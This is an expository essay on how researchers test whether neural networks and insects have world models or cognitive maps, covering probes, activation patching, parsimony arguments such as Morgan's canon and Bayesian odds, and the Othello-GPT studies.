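Decoding alone shows only that a network has what *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a world model in the weak sense. In the paper's strong sense, a world model must also be coherent, affect what the network does and support generalisation to new situations.

Researchers intervene on a hidden state to test its effect on behaviour. They can delete part of the state by setting it to zero or to its average, edit it so that a probe would read a different value, or replace it with the state from another input (*activation patching*). The explanation under test should predict what will change and what will stay the same.

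A drop in performance after damaging units is, on its own, weak evidence that a network uses the information decoded from them. Lin and colleagues scrambled the outputs of the 32 units that carried the most information about their agent's location, in a layer that processes the contents of its memory. The agent's average journey lengthened from 1,065 to 2,794 frames, while scrambling the 32 units with the least information about location had no effect. The comparison shows that the first group of units mattered, but not that the agent used them to tell where it was, because an agent with blurred vision would also take longer routes.

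A more convincing intervention makes the network behave as if it were somewhere else. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) trained a simulated agent to move along a track and stop in a reward zone. The agent received its speed at each step, and on half of the trials a signal also marked the zone. It found unmarked zones even at speeds it had not met in training, so it was tracking distance, not just time.

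The two main components of the network's activity encoded the agent's location on the track. Hawes and Nolan fixed these components at their values for a chosen location while the agent moved. The agent never stopped when the chosen location was far from the reward zone, but stopped everywhere along the track when it was in the zone or just before it. This is what should happen if the network uses the components as its estimate of position.

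The network therefore has a position that a probe can read and that controls its behaviour. When Hawes and Nolan held the agent's estimated position far from the zone, it ignored the signal that it had arrived. In this it resembled the desert ants that ran away from their own nest. But the agent found the unmarked zones by path integration, which needs only a running total of its movements and one remembered goal. Decoding and intervention together can thus establish a causal world model in Li and colleagues' sense without establishing a map.

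Interventions can also mislead. Training fits a network's later layers to the hidden states that normally reach them, so an edit that produces a very different state may change the output for reasons unrelated to the information the researcher meant to alter. In Hawes and Nolan's example, strengthening all the connections between the network's units by 10% cut the agent's success rate to 12.8%, but it also drove the network's activity far outside its usual range. A researcher who saw only the drop in performance might wrongly conclude that the change had erased the network's information about the agent's position.

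The researchers could exclude this explanation for another intervention, because it kept the network's activity within its usual range. Holding the sixth component of that activity fixed reduced success in unmarked zones by 93% but hardly affected how well they could decode the agent's location, so the component must matter for something else.

If an edit puts the network in an abnormal state, the network may fall back on a default answer that happens to match the prediction. Researchers can guard against this by checking whether the edited states resemble ordinary ones and whether random edits of the same size have the same effect. Patching helps because the replacement comes from a real input, although the combination of old and new states may still be unusual. Li and colleagues recommend tests outside the normal range. These tests should therefore change as little as possible beyond the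 information being tested.

A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the network uses the fact it decodes. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that probes for spatial facts in language models scored at most 0.37 to 0.40, yet patching the middle layers reliably changed the models' answers in the expected direction. In the chess networks described earlier, probes decoded the board well, but the decoded board state seemed to play no causal role in most moves. The 2026 paper also found that the language models used largely separate spatial features for different tasks, whereas a map would serve many purposes.

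Even an edit that works as predicted may not have changed a unified world model. Qin and colleagues told models that Alice has a daughter Beth. They then replaced part of what a model had stored about Alice with the corresponding part about Daisy from another story. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it named Daisy as Beth's mother. No single family tree is consistent with both answers, so the model must have used separate memories for the two questions. A researcher who had asked only about Beth's mother might have concluded that the edit had rearranged a single family tree.

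### A map or path integration inside a transformer

Baumgartner and colleagues used probes and interventions to try to distinguish a map from path integration in transformers. They wrote walks on a four-by-four grid as text, such as "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef", where the two-letter names stand for places. The names changed with every grid, so a network had to work out the layout from the walk.

They trained three networks with 124 million parameters each. The first learned to predict the next step of random walks. The second read a tour that visited all sixteen places once and had to produce the shortest path between two of them. The third was a copy of the second, trained further on the same task with partial random walks in place of complete tours.

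| | Random walks | Shortest paths after tours | Shortest paths after random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar tasks | Over 96% after 30 steps | 100% | Over 97% |
| Accuracy on a five-by-five grid | 98.3% | 3.6% on paths from edge to opposite edge | 42.2% on average |
| Arrangement of places in the hidden states | A clear grid in the middle layers | Mirror-image places nearly identical | A noisy grid |
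| Depends on past direction words | Until about layer 8 | In all 12 layers | In all 12 layers |

The random-walk network seemed to change its method as a walk went on. After two or three steps it was always right, but it strongly favoured reversing the last step. That move is always legal, so the early success required no knowledge of the layout. By about 11 steps its accuracy had fallen to 71%, and it recovered only after the walk had covered much more of the grid.

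A linear probe for the coordinates of places scored only 0.15 at layer 1 of this network, but about 0.93 at layer 8. Baumgartner and colleagues report no control with random labels or an untrained network. The low score at layer 1 partly makes up for this, because it shows that the probe could not recover the coordinates from just any hidden states.

They also report that the probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.04, and take this as evidence of a genuine coordinate system. This is weak evidence because the hidden state has 768 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. Sixteen arbitrary codes, one for each place, could give the same result. The plots of the hidden states are stronger evidence because the states' two main directions of variation lined up with the grid,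 which we would not expect from arbitrary codes.

How much the probe's score of 0.93 shows also depends on where the walks began. If they all began on the same square, the network could get the coordinates just by summing the moves. If they began on random squares, that sum would give only the distance and direction from an unknown start, and no probe of it could score above 0.5. To reach 0.93, the network would also have had to infer where the edges were, for example from how far west the walk had already gone.

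The arrangement changed again in the last layer, where the four central places merged into one cluster and places on the edges grouped together if they allowed the same moves. The network had apparently replaced coordinates with the information needed for the next prediction.

### What deleting the directions shows

Baumgartner and colleagues' main intervention tested when the random-walk network stopped needing its past moves. They gave it loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", after which the correct next name is "aa". They set the hidden states of all the direction words except the last to zero at the input to one layer, then let the computation continue.

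For a loop of two moves, out and back, accuracy was 65% when the researchers deleted the directions at layer 1 and 100% when they deleted them at layer 2. Several parts of layer 1 attend to the place before the current one, which is enough to answer with the previous name. For loops of four to twelve moves, accuracy was near zero when they deleted the directions in the early layers and 100% when they did so at layer 8 or later. By then, the network had moved whatever it needed from the directions into other hidden states. In the networks trained on shortest paths, deleting the directions did less damage in later layers but did not suddenly become harmless at any layer.

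In a separate patching experiment, the researchers copied layer 1's output at a direction word in one walk into the same position in another walk. In 97.4% of trials, the network named the place that lay in the transplanted direction from its current location, as predicted. Layer 1 therefore produces something like an instruction to move in a given direction, and this instruction works from different places.

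Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the random-walk network has something like a cognitive map, while the others keep relying on path integration. But a network could stop needing the directions because it has finished adding them up, as an ant does to compute its home vector. The deletion experiment shows when the sum is complete, but it cannot distinguish a stored sum from a map, because deleting the directions would leave either intact.

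The loop task requires more than keeping one running total. When the moves add up to zero, the network has to find the name of the starting position, and in longer walks it also has to name places it passed. It could do this by attaching its running total to each name as it reads it, much as an ant might store a vector for each feeder. That would be a memory of several places in a common frame, but nobody tested whether this network could set a course between two of them.

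The networks trained on shortest paths did set such courses, and the third network usually succeeded on the familiar grid. Their dependence on the direction words doesn't show that they were path integrating. They might have stored links such as "cd is east of ab" at those words and looked them up when they needed a route, as Qin and colleagues' models did with family relationships. Deleting the direction words would destroy this graph of links just as it would disrupt path integration.

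Setting hidden states to zero also creates conditions that didn't occur in training. This doesn't weaken the finding for the later layers of the random-walk network, because the network kept working. But the unfamiliar conditions might have caused some of the damage elsewhere. Replacing the values along the directions with their average, or with values from other walks, would be a better test.

### A test with misleading directions

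The place names make a stronger test possible because they can serve as landmarks in a displacement test. They give a network the second source of information it needs to correct a wrong running total.

Suppose the random-walk network reads a walk that has already visited the whole grid. The experimenter then changes one direction word, so that a move north appears as a move east, but leaves the place names correct. A few steps later, the walk is at column 1, row 2, but a running total of the direction words gives column 2, row 1. The last word is "EAST", and the network must name the next place.

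If the network relies on the running total, it should output the name of the place in column 3, row 1. If it has identified its current location, it should output the name of the place in column 2, row 2. The experimenter should use only walks that have never gone directly between the current place and its eastern neighbour, in either direction. Otherwise, the network could repeat a step from earlier in its input.

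The experiment needs two controls. In the first, the experimenter falsifies a move during the network's first visit to part of the grid, when the names are new and can't reveal the error. Either kind of network should then be misled. In the second, the experimenter asks for steps that the walk has already made. If the network fails on those after a false move late in the walk, the contradiction has probably confused it, and the main result can't be interpreted.

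Passing this test would show that the network can find its position from familiar names, but not how it stores the layout. Qin and colleagues' method could show whether it stores coordinates or links. They gave each model two stories that differed only in the first relationship. Beth is Alice's daughter in one and her mother in the other. In both, Carol is Beth's daughter. They replaced the hidden states from the second part of the first story with those from the same part of the second story. If the model had given Carol a position based on everything before her, it should have answered as though the second story were true. If it had stored only her link to Beth, its answers should still have matched the first story. The models' answers mostly matched the first story, although some answers about families shifted towards the second.

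The same exchange would work with two walks whose second halves have the same names and moves but start from different positions. The experimenter would replace the second half's hidden states at layer 8 in one walk with those from the other, then ask the network for a step that crosses from one half to the other. If the network stores coordinates, it would answer with the place that was correct in the donor walk, whereas if it stores links, it would answer with the place that was correct in the original walk.

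The network would still have to set courses to show that it has a cognitive map. The experimenter could train it briefly on routes between a few pairs of places and test it on other pairs. Finally, the experimenter could change the stored position of one place and ask for routes to and from it. If the network has a single map, the routes in both directions should change together. If only one direction changed, as with Beth and Daisy, the network would be using separate memories.

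## What parsimony can and cannot decide

Tests that separate a map from its rivals are hard to design, and many of them remain undone. Meanwhile, some researchers choose between explanations by *parsimony*, the preference for simpler ones. In the insect dispute, their argument has three premises:

- Mechanisms that biologists have already found in insects, such as path integration and view matching, are enough to explain the behaviour.
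- When several explanations are sufficient, scientists should accept the simplest.
- An explanation without a map is simpler than one with a map.

If path integration and view matching are enough to explain how insects navigate, nobody should attribute a map to insects. The same argument counts against attributing a world model to a trained network if heuristics are enough to explain its behavior.

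### Morgan's canon and its descendants

People often call the preference for simplicity Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes his statement that "plurality should not be posited without necessity".

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a related rule for animals, known as Morgan's canon. The rule is not to attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could produce it. Morgan's dog, for example, could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, but a visitor might have thought that it understood latches.

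Morgan did not base his rule on simplicity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes his warning that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He thought it was often simpler to explain an animal's behaviour in the same way as a person's, and he wanted to discourage that habit.

Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes several versions of the rule. Under a strict version, researchers accept the lower explanation whenever it fits the data. Under a milder one, they don't accept the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower, but they can remain undecided. Cruse and Wehner come close to the strict version, since they would drop the map, the more complex hypothesis, if a decentralised network is enough. Cheung and colleagues are closer to the milder version, since they demand results that no other known mechanism can explain.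 They conclude that the 2014 bee experiment added nothing to the debate, but they don't conclude that bees lack a map.

### Are the simple mechanisms enough?

Cruse and Wehner also write that a map in insects would become more probable if nobody could find a sufficient network without one. Finding such a network should therefore make a map less probable, but how much less depends on how surprising the success is. A model with enough adjustable parts might have succeeded whether or not insects have maps.

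The mechanisms must also explain all the results together. Suppose a model reproduces one experiment only if remembered views have more than twice as much influence as path integration, and another only if they have less than twice as much. Then no single version of the model explains both experiments.

Navinet, the model that grew out of Cruse and Wehner's work, has changed as new results came in. In the 2011 version, one memory nearly always determined the course. But ants sometimes take an intermediate course when two cues conflict, so Wehner and colleagues revised the model in 2016 to blend the directions. A 2018 version reproduced the flights from the 2014 bee experiment. Revising a model is normal in science, but the argument from parsimony holds only if one version, with the same settings throughout, reproduces both the old results and the new ones.

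Experimenters can make such a model less flexible by measuring its weights separately. Suppose path integration points an ant north and a familiar view points it 60 degrees east of north. If the ant walks 20 degrees east of north, path integration had about 1.9 times as much influence as the view. According to Dhein, Wehner's group takes the weights in its models from such experiments. A model's success is much more impressive when its weights were measured beforehand than when they were chosen to fit. Menzel's objection that the group's weights come from walking ants is therefore serious when the model is applied to bees.

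Another approach is to remove one of the simple mechanisms. Menzel and colleagues published an experiment in 2000 in which bees fed at a dish that circled the hive once every three hours, so they could not learn a fixed vector home from it. The researchers expected these bees to need several displacements before they got home quickly, but the bees got home quickly the first time. A stored vector from the feeder can't explain this. Views or local vectors from earlier exploratory flights might, and the researchers did not claim at the time to have proved that bees have a map.

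The suggestion that a network might be relying entirely on heuristics is only a conjecture until someone writes those heuristics down as a program and runs it on every test the network has passed.

### Several meanings of "simpler"

Even if two explanations are both sufficient, which one is simpler depends on what we count:

| What we count | Which explanation of insect navigation is simpler |
|---|---|
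| Rank of the mental faculty | Vectors and views |
| Kinds of mechanism | Vectors and views, if an insect with a map has these mechanisms as well |
| Amount to remember | Vectors and views for a few goals, a map for many |
| Time needed to choose a course | Vectors and views, according to Cruse and Wehner, because combining memories takes time |
| Adjustable numbers in the model | Either, depending on the details of the models |
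| Evolutionary changes | A map, if insects and mammals inherited one from a common ancestor |

The last of these is stronger for chimpanzees and humans, who are close relatives, than for bees and rats, whose ancestors separated more than 500 million years ago.

Suppose a bee knows 30 landmarks and only needs to get home. It can store one compass direction for each landmark, which takes 30 numbers. A map of the landmarks and the hive needs two coordinates for each of 31 places, or 62 numbers. If the bee has five goals, it needs 150 directions, while a map of all 35 places needs only 70 numbers. To use the map, the bee also needs a way to calculate a course, but the same method works for any number of goals.

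A map can be the simpler explanation because it replaces many special rules. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued for such richer mechanisms. Fitzpatrick cites his claim that the usual models of learning by association can't explain even standard conditioning experiments, and that models in which animals store and process information do better. If Gallistel is right, psychologists treated association as the safe default for decades without checking how much it could explain.

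The same conflict arises in the dispute over whether chimpanzees know what others have seen. Brian Hare and colleagues had a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Subordinates preferred a piece that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant, but had no preference for one behind a transparent barrier. They also preferred food that researchers had put down while the dominant was away. The hypothesis that subordinates go for food they believe the dominant has not seen would explain all these results. Alternatively, they might follow a separate rule for each situation and have no beliefs about what the dominant saw. *Snipping or Editing?* describes how both sides claim parsimony, one because its hypothesis unifies the results and the other because it doesn't assume that chimpanzees have beliefs about another animal's mind.

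Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, compares such hypotheses using the Akaike information criterion, a standard statistical measure. It gives a model the score

ln P(data | model with its best-fitting settings) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. Extra parameters always help a model fit the data it was adjusted to, but some of that improvement comes from fitting accidents, and subtracting *k* corrects for this. Sober's version of the separate rules has six parameters, and his version of the single belief has two. To get the same score, the separate rules must make the data *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable. Each new kind of experiment that needs its own rule raises this threshold. Morgan's canon would favour the separate rules however many there were, because it ranks kinds of faculty and ignores the number of parameters.

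Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data of the same kind, so a good score doesn't show that the model is true. A model known to be false can score better than a true one. If a model in which bees use a map scored best, biologists would have a reason to use it to predict flights, but they would still need to find out whether bees have a map.

*The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* says there is no systematic way to choose between conflicting parsimony claims. A researcher who calls an explanation simpler should therefore specify what they are counting and why it bears on what the animal or network does.

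### Why the default needs evidence

Probability theory alone does not favour the explanation without a map. On that explanation, the insect does path integration and has *no* map, and the rules of probability do not make this more likely in advance than path integration with a map. They do make "it does path integration" at least as probable as "it does path integration and has a map", because the second claim entails the first. But no experiment could reverse that ordering, whereas supporters of the canon accept that evidence can sometimes justify the higher explanation.

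Sober compares the default preference for lower faculties to assuming that a basket is more likely to hold one apple than two. Before looking inside, we have no reason to assume this unless we know something about such baskets. The preference for lower faculties also needs support, for example from how often they occur in related species. Sober applies Bertrand Russell's remark about "theft over honest toil" to anyone who assumes the preference without support.

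Morgan tried to provide that support by appealing to evolution. Sober once thought Morgan's argument failed, but in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend its logic, though they do not set out to defend the canon itself. Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. So if the lower faculty already produces some behaviour, that behaviour gives no reason to think that a higher faculty evolved. Neither assumption automatically holds for networks. Training might produce a world model in a network that never had the corresponding heuristics, or replace heuristics with a model that produces the same behaviour more efficiently.

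Supporters of the canon often justify it as protection against reading human abilities into animals. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's face and posture. Fitzpatrick replies that denying a capacity an animal has is also an error, and that the canon makes this error more likely. His example is von Frisch's discovery of the honeybee dance. For decades, the evidence also fitted the simpler idea that bees followed the scent of returning foragers. If von Frisch had accepted that idea as the default, he might have stopped investigating.

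A badly designed test can have the same effect. An essay in Asterisk describes how gibbons failed to use tools lying on the ground because their hands, suited to swinging through trees, are bad at picking things up. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. The essay also describes Noam Chomsky's prediction that ChatGPT might misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John won't talk to anyone. Readers who tried the sentence found that ChatGPT understood it.

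Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a rule he calls *evidentialism*, under which we accept an explanation only if the evidence gives some reason to prefer it to the alternatives, whether they are higher or lower. This seems right, and it allows background knowledge to count. Biologists can start with low odds that a species with a tiny brain has a map, as long as they have reasons for those odds. People may also have practical reasons to be cautious, but these don't make a world model any less likely to exist. For example, an engineer might refuse to rely on a network's world model without very strong evidence, because the system would be dangerous if the network didn't have one.

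### Why the two camps weigh evidence differently

Dhein traces the insect dispute to differences in what the two camps want to explain, which animals they study and which mistakes they most fear. Wehner warns against assuming that an animal solves a problem the way a person would. Menzel is more worried about what the primatologist Frans de Waal calls "anthropodenial", the refusal to see similarities between humans and other animals.

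Their methods encourage these attitudes. Wehner's ants walk over flat ground, so researchers can put cues in conflict and measure the resulting course precisely. This makes it natural to explain navigation as a combination of separate mechanisms. Menzel also studies how restrained bees in the laboratory learn to associate signals with food, using the reflex that makes a bee extend its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae. The results looked so much like those from vertebrates that he came to doubt that small brains use simpler strategies than large ones.

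Dhein traces the difference to the 1930s and the American zoologist Wallace Craig's theory of instinct. A hungry chicken, for example, searches the grass flexibly until it sees an insect, which triggers the fixed act of pecking. Tolman based a theory of purposeful learning on the flexible search. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the European tradition of studying animals in natural conditions, reserved the word "instinct" for the fixed act. Dhein places Wehner in Lorenz's tradition and sees Menzel as combining it with Tolman's.

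Wehner, Thierry Hoinville and Cruse objected to this account in a reply later in 2023, *On the "cognitive map debate" in insect navigation*. They denied that their model explains navigation by mere instinct or by processes at the edge of the nervous system. They said the model came from early work on control systems in biology and from studying how insects live. They also rejected the label "anti-cognitive map", arguing that they had found no need for a metric map to explain the results.

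This history is not evidence about bees, whoever is right about it. *Multiscale Modeling in Neuroethology* points to the missing evidence, which is about how networks of neurons produce an insect's path. The two camps disagree about this, though they largely accept the same descriptions of individual neurons and the same records of insects' paths.

Some of their disagreements do bear on the evidence. Menzel argues that an ant making a few trips across ground without extended landmarks will show only limited ways of navigating. This is a good reason not to generalise from ants in such places. Similarly, a network's success on a task that heuristics can solve is a poor guide to what else it can do.

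### Comparing how well the explanations predict

Bayes' rule separates the odds a researcher starts with from what the evidence adds. Suppose someone thinks that a map is four times less likely than a rival explanation based on vectors, so the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Result | Probability with a map | Probability with vectors | Odds for a map afterwards |
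|---|---|---|---|
| The insect takes a novel shortcut | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| It passes a test that vectors should fail | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
| It fails that test | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

Each row starts from the same prior odds. The shortcut raises the probability of a map only from 20% to 22%, even though the map predicted it very well. Passing the harder test raises the probability to 67%, although the map predicted that result with less confidence. Failing that test would lower the probability to about 5%.

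People with different starting points can use the same numbers. Suppose a sceptic starts with odds of 1 to 20 that the insect has a map, and a supporter starts with odds of 2 to 1. The shortcut barely changes their odds. Passing the harder test multiplies both by 8, to 0.4 and 16. If the insect passes another equally strong and independent test, the odds rise to 3.2 and 128, so both people now think a map is more likely than not.

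This calculation also penalises flexibility without a separate rule about simplicity. Suppose a model based on vectors and views could produce any of ten headings, depending on a setting that nobody has measured. Whichever of these headings the insect chooses, some setting will fit it perfectly. But if all ten were equally likely before the experiment, the model gave the observed heading a probability of only 0.1. In general, the probability to use is the average over the possible settings, Σ P(setting) × P(result | setting), not the value for the best-fitting setting. If earlier experiments have fixed the setting and it predicts the observed heading, the result supports the model much more strongly.

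The map hypothesis has to meet the same standard. If someone explains every success by the map and every failure by the insect's decision not to use it, the hypothesis is also so flexible that successes give it little support.

Cheung and colleagues' rule for proof corresponds to a result that would almost never occur under any known rival explanation. Such a result would be very strong evidence, but weaker results can count too. In either case, the calculation compares only the explanations included in it.

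### Does training favour simple solutions?

We can ask which explanation of a network is simplest for a researcher to write down, and also which solution is simplest for the network to store and learn.

*Description length* makes the researcher's version precise. An explanation H of some data D has a total length of

L(H) + L(D | H)

where the first term is the length of the explanation and the second is the length of whatever must be added to recover the data exactly. Sober notes that this idea has developed into another criterion for choosing between models.

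Two people have the same random lists of moves on the four-by-four board described earlier, and one has to send the other the open directions at the end of each list. There are nine possible answers, so sending each one separately takes four bits. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program that tracks the counter's column and row takes 2,000 bits, and that a short set of heuristics takes 500 bits and is right 90% of the time. Marking and correcting the heuristics' mistakes then takes about 0.77 bits per case.

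| Number of cases | Table of answers | Heuristics and corrections | Tracking the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 bits | 577 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 4,000 bits | 1,269 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 40,000 bits | 8,190 bits | 2,000 bits |

The table is the shortest description when there are only a few cases, the heuristics are shortest for an intermediate number, and the tracking program is shortest once there are about 2,000. Whether a preference for short descriptions favours heuristics or a world model therefore depends on the number of cases.

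Ordinary training rewards correct predictions and does not measure description length. A large network has room to memorise many cases, so experiments are needed to find out whether it learns a short solution. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues studied small networks that sort strings of bits into two classes. Random parameters were far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. This bias was strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions. When the researchers weakened the bias by changing how they chose the initial parameters, the networks generalised less well from data with a simple structure.

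*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Vikrant Varma and colleagues, 2023) tested something close to the comparison in the table. Networks that learn clock arithmetic sometimes memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule only much later. Varma and colleagues proposed that the general rule takes longer to learn but can make equally confident predictions with smaller parameters, which their training procedure favoured. Memorising requires larger parameters with every extra example, while the rule requires about the same size however many examples there are. They therefore predicted, and then observed, that a network that had learned the rule would go back to memorising if they continued its training on a small enough set of examples.

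These were small networks with artificial tasks, so the results may not carry over to large language models. Such networks also don't always find solutions that seem simple to people. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one network did clock arithmetic by turning numbers into angles and using trigonometric identities to add them (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). A researcher who looked only for the method taught in schools would have missed this.

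A bias towards simplicity favours simple solutions to the training task, and that task may not require a full model of the world. For a network trained only on shortest paths through Manhattan, a collection of local rules might be simpler than a street map that also covers wrong turns. The bias would then make heuristics *more* likely. Evidence about training can help a researcher choose prior odds, but only after the researcher has worked out what the simplest solution to that task would be.

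### Maps and rules in the same network

The odds in the example assumed that either the map or the rival was true, but a network can contain both. In Varma and colleagues' account, the memorised answers and the general rule coexist for part of training and both contribute to the output. The random-walk network of Baumgartner and colleagues relied at first on reversing its last step and used the layout only later in the walk. Researchers have also found local rules in Othello-GPT, the standard example of a network with a model of the board.

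Jeffery and colleagues describe one intermediate possibility, a vector map that connects several fixed points without placing the whole space in one common frame. *The internal maps of insects* accepts that vectors with a common origin amount to an implicit map, and argues that biologists should instead ask whether insects can use it flexibly, for example to plan a route.

Sometimes "map" and "rules" describe the same mechanism at different levels. The program that tracks the counter's column and row is made entirely of small rules that together track the state of the board. Finding rules in a network is therefore evidence against a world model only if those rules produce the output without using such a state.

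When a network contains both a world model and heuristics that bypass it, a researcher can measure how much each contributes by collecting inputs on which the two give different answers and counting how often the network gives each answer. If it gives the world model's answer on 150 of 200 such inputs and the heuristics' answer on the other 50, the world model determines the output in 75% of these conflicts. This share may be very different for familiar and unusual inputs, so the researcher should measure it separately for each.

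## A full assessment of one claim: Othello-GPT and the board

Since 2022, researchers have probed Othello-GPT, edited its hidden states, forced it into unusual positions and examined its individual neurons. This makes it the best case for a full assessment of a world-model claim.

### The game and the network

Two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four central squares, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, in any direction, between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move misses a turn.

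Because of these captures, a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square. For example, the disc on D5 starts white. Black can capture it by playing C5, White can recapture it with C6, and Black can take it again with D6. The disc changes colour three times, although nobody plays on D5. If Black plays D6 first and C5 third, the game reaches the same board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move. It is a transformer with eight layers, about 25 million parameters and a hidden state of 512 numbers for each move. It receives each of the 60 playable squares as a separate word, with nothing to indicate that C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. Most later work uses the version trained on random games. The best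 possible prediction for those games gives every legal move the same probability, so skill at Othello is irrelevant to the task.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that the network's hidden state represents what is on each of the 64 squares, and that the network uses this to work out which moves are legal. Three rival explanations would also account for legal moves:

- The network has memorised games, and recalls which moves followed the same opening or a very similar one.
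- The network keeps a running tally of which squares the players have used and who played where, without working out the captures. This would be a counterpart of path integration.
- The network goes from the moves to an answer by local rules that usually work, without representing the board on the way. One such rule is that corners are seldom legal early in the game and often legal near the end.

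### Legal moves in unfamiliar games

In games held back from training, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but its error rate was only 0.02%.

Memorised games therefore can't explain much beyond the opening. There are also more than 24 million legal ways to play the first ten moves, so 20 million games can't cover them all. One weakness of the test is that the training games included many of the boards that can follow C5, because other orders of play lead to them. But to recognise one of these boards from an unfamiliar list of moves, the network would have to compute the board from the moves, which is the ability in question.

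This test doesn't rule out local rules. A pure tally looks doubtful, because legality depends on who holds each disc, but we can't tell from the error rate how well a tally with good shortcuts would do.

### Reading and changing the board

Li and colleagues next trained probes to read from the hidden state whether each square was empty, black or white. They used both linear probes and small two-layer networks. The table gives the error rate at the best layer for each:

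| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

An untrained network passes on the moves in scrambled form, so its hidden state contains roughly the information in a tally. The two-layer probe could not turn this into an accurate board. The probe's success on the trained network must therefore come mostly from what that network had computed, which is strong evidence that the trained network does more than keep a tally. But the trained network might still compute a board without using it.

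The researchers edited the hidden state until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square. If the edited board had *n* legal moves, they took the network's *n* most probable moves and counted as errors every illegal move included and every legal move left out. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board after the edit, compared with 2.68 when its predictions without the edit were scored against the same edited boards.

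They repeated this on boards that no legal game can produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Memorised games can't explain this, because no such games exist to memorise. A tally can't explain it either, since the list of moves stayed the same. Local rules that bypass the board would also have left the predictions unchanged, so they can't be the network's main method in these positions.

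The researchers had to repeat the edit in several successive layers because the network partly restored the original disc after the first edit. Later layers evidently still had access to information about the real game.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues' linear probes failed, which seemed to show that the network stored the board in a complicated form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, whereas the probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white. The network's labels swap after every turn.

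Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *m* × *t* = +1. A weighted sum of *m* and *t* can't give their product, so a linear probe for black discs fails even if the hidden state contains both. Such a probe was about 75% accurate in Nanda and colleagues' tests, roughly what it would score by identifying the empty squares and guessing the colour of every disc. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6% accurate.

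This removes most of the worry that a powerful probe had computed the board itself. It also allows much simpler edits. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the hidden state changed a disc's owner and left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the direction for "empty" erased a disc and left 0.02 errors per board.

The tally explanation was partly right. Once someone has played on a square, it stays occupied, so a record of past moves is enough to tell which squares are empty. The network has such a record almost immediately. After the first layer's attention step, which gathers information from earlier moves, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. But a record of which squares have been played doesn't give the colours of the discs on them.

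The researchers also found some evidence for local rules. If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, the moves often appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The same thing happened when the researchers checked only the discs that made each move legal, rather than the whole board.

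The network still uses the board late in the game, even though most empty squares are then legal moves and it may need little more than a list of the empty squares. Edits in the second half of the game reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network uses several mechanisms in parallel.

### A thousand patterns

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, studied how the network computes the board and the legal moves. Their best guess was that it combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board, but they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact procedure.

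One of the rules applies when a player has just moved on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. A neuron in an early layer then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often correct, because the player who moved on A4 is now the opponent and may have captured those discs. But the rule also applies when B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move. In the cases that Lin and colleagues examined, later layers corrected this mistake.

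They also found neurons that detect legal moves. A move is legal if the square is empty and, in at least one direction, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs runs from it to one of the player's own. Across the board, 1,036 such patterns can make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly, and each of these neurons responded to one or more patterns that made the same move legal.

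Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, which predicts the neuron's activity from a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (*R*² above 0.7).

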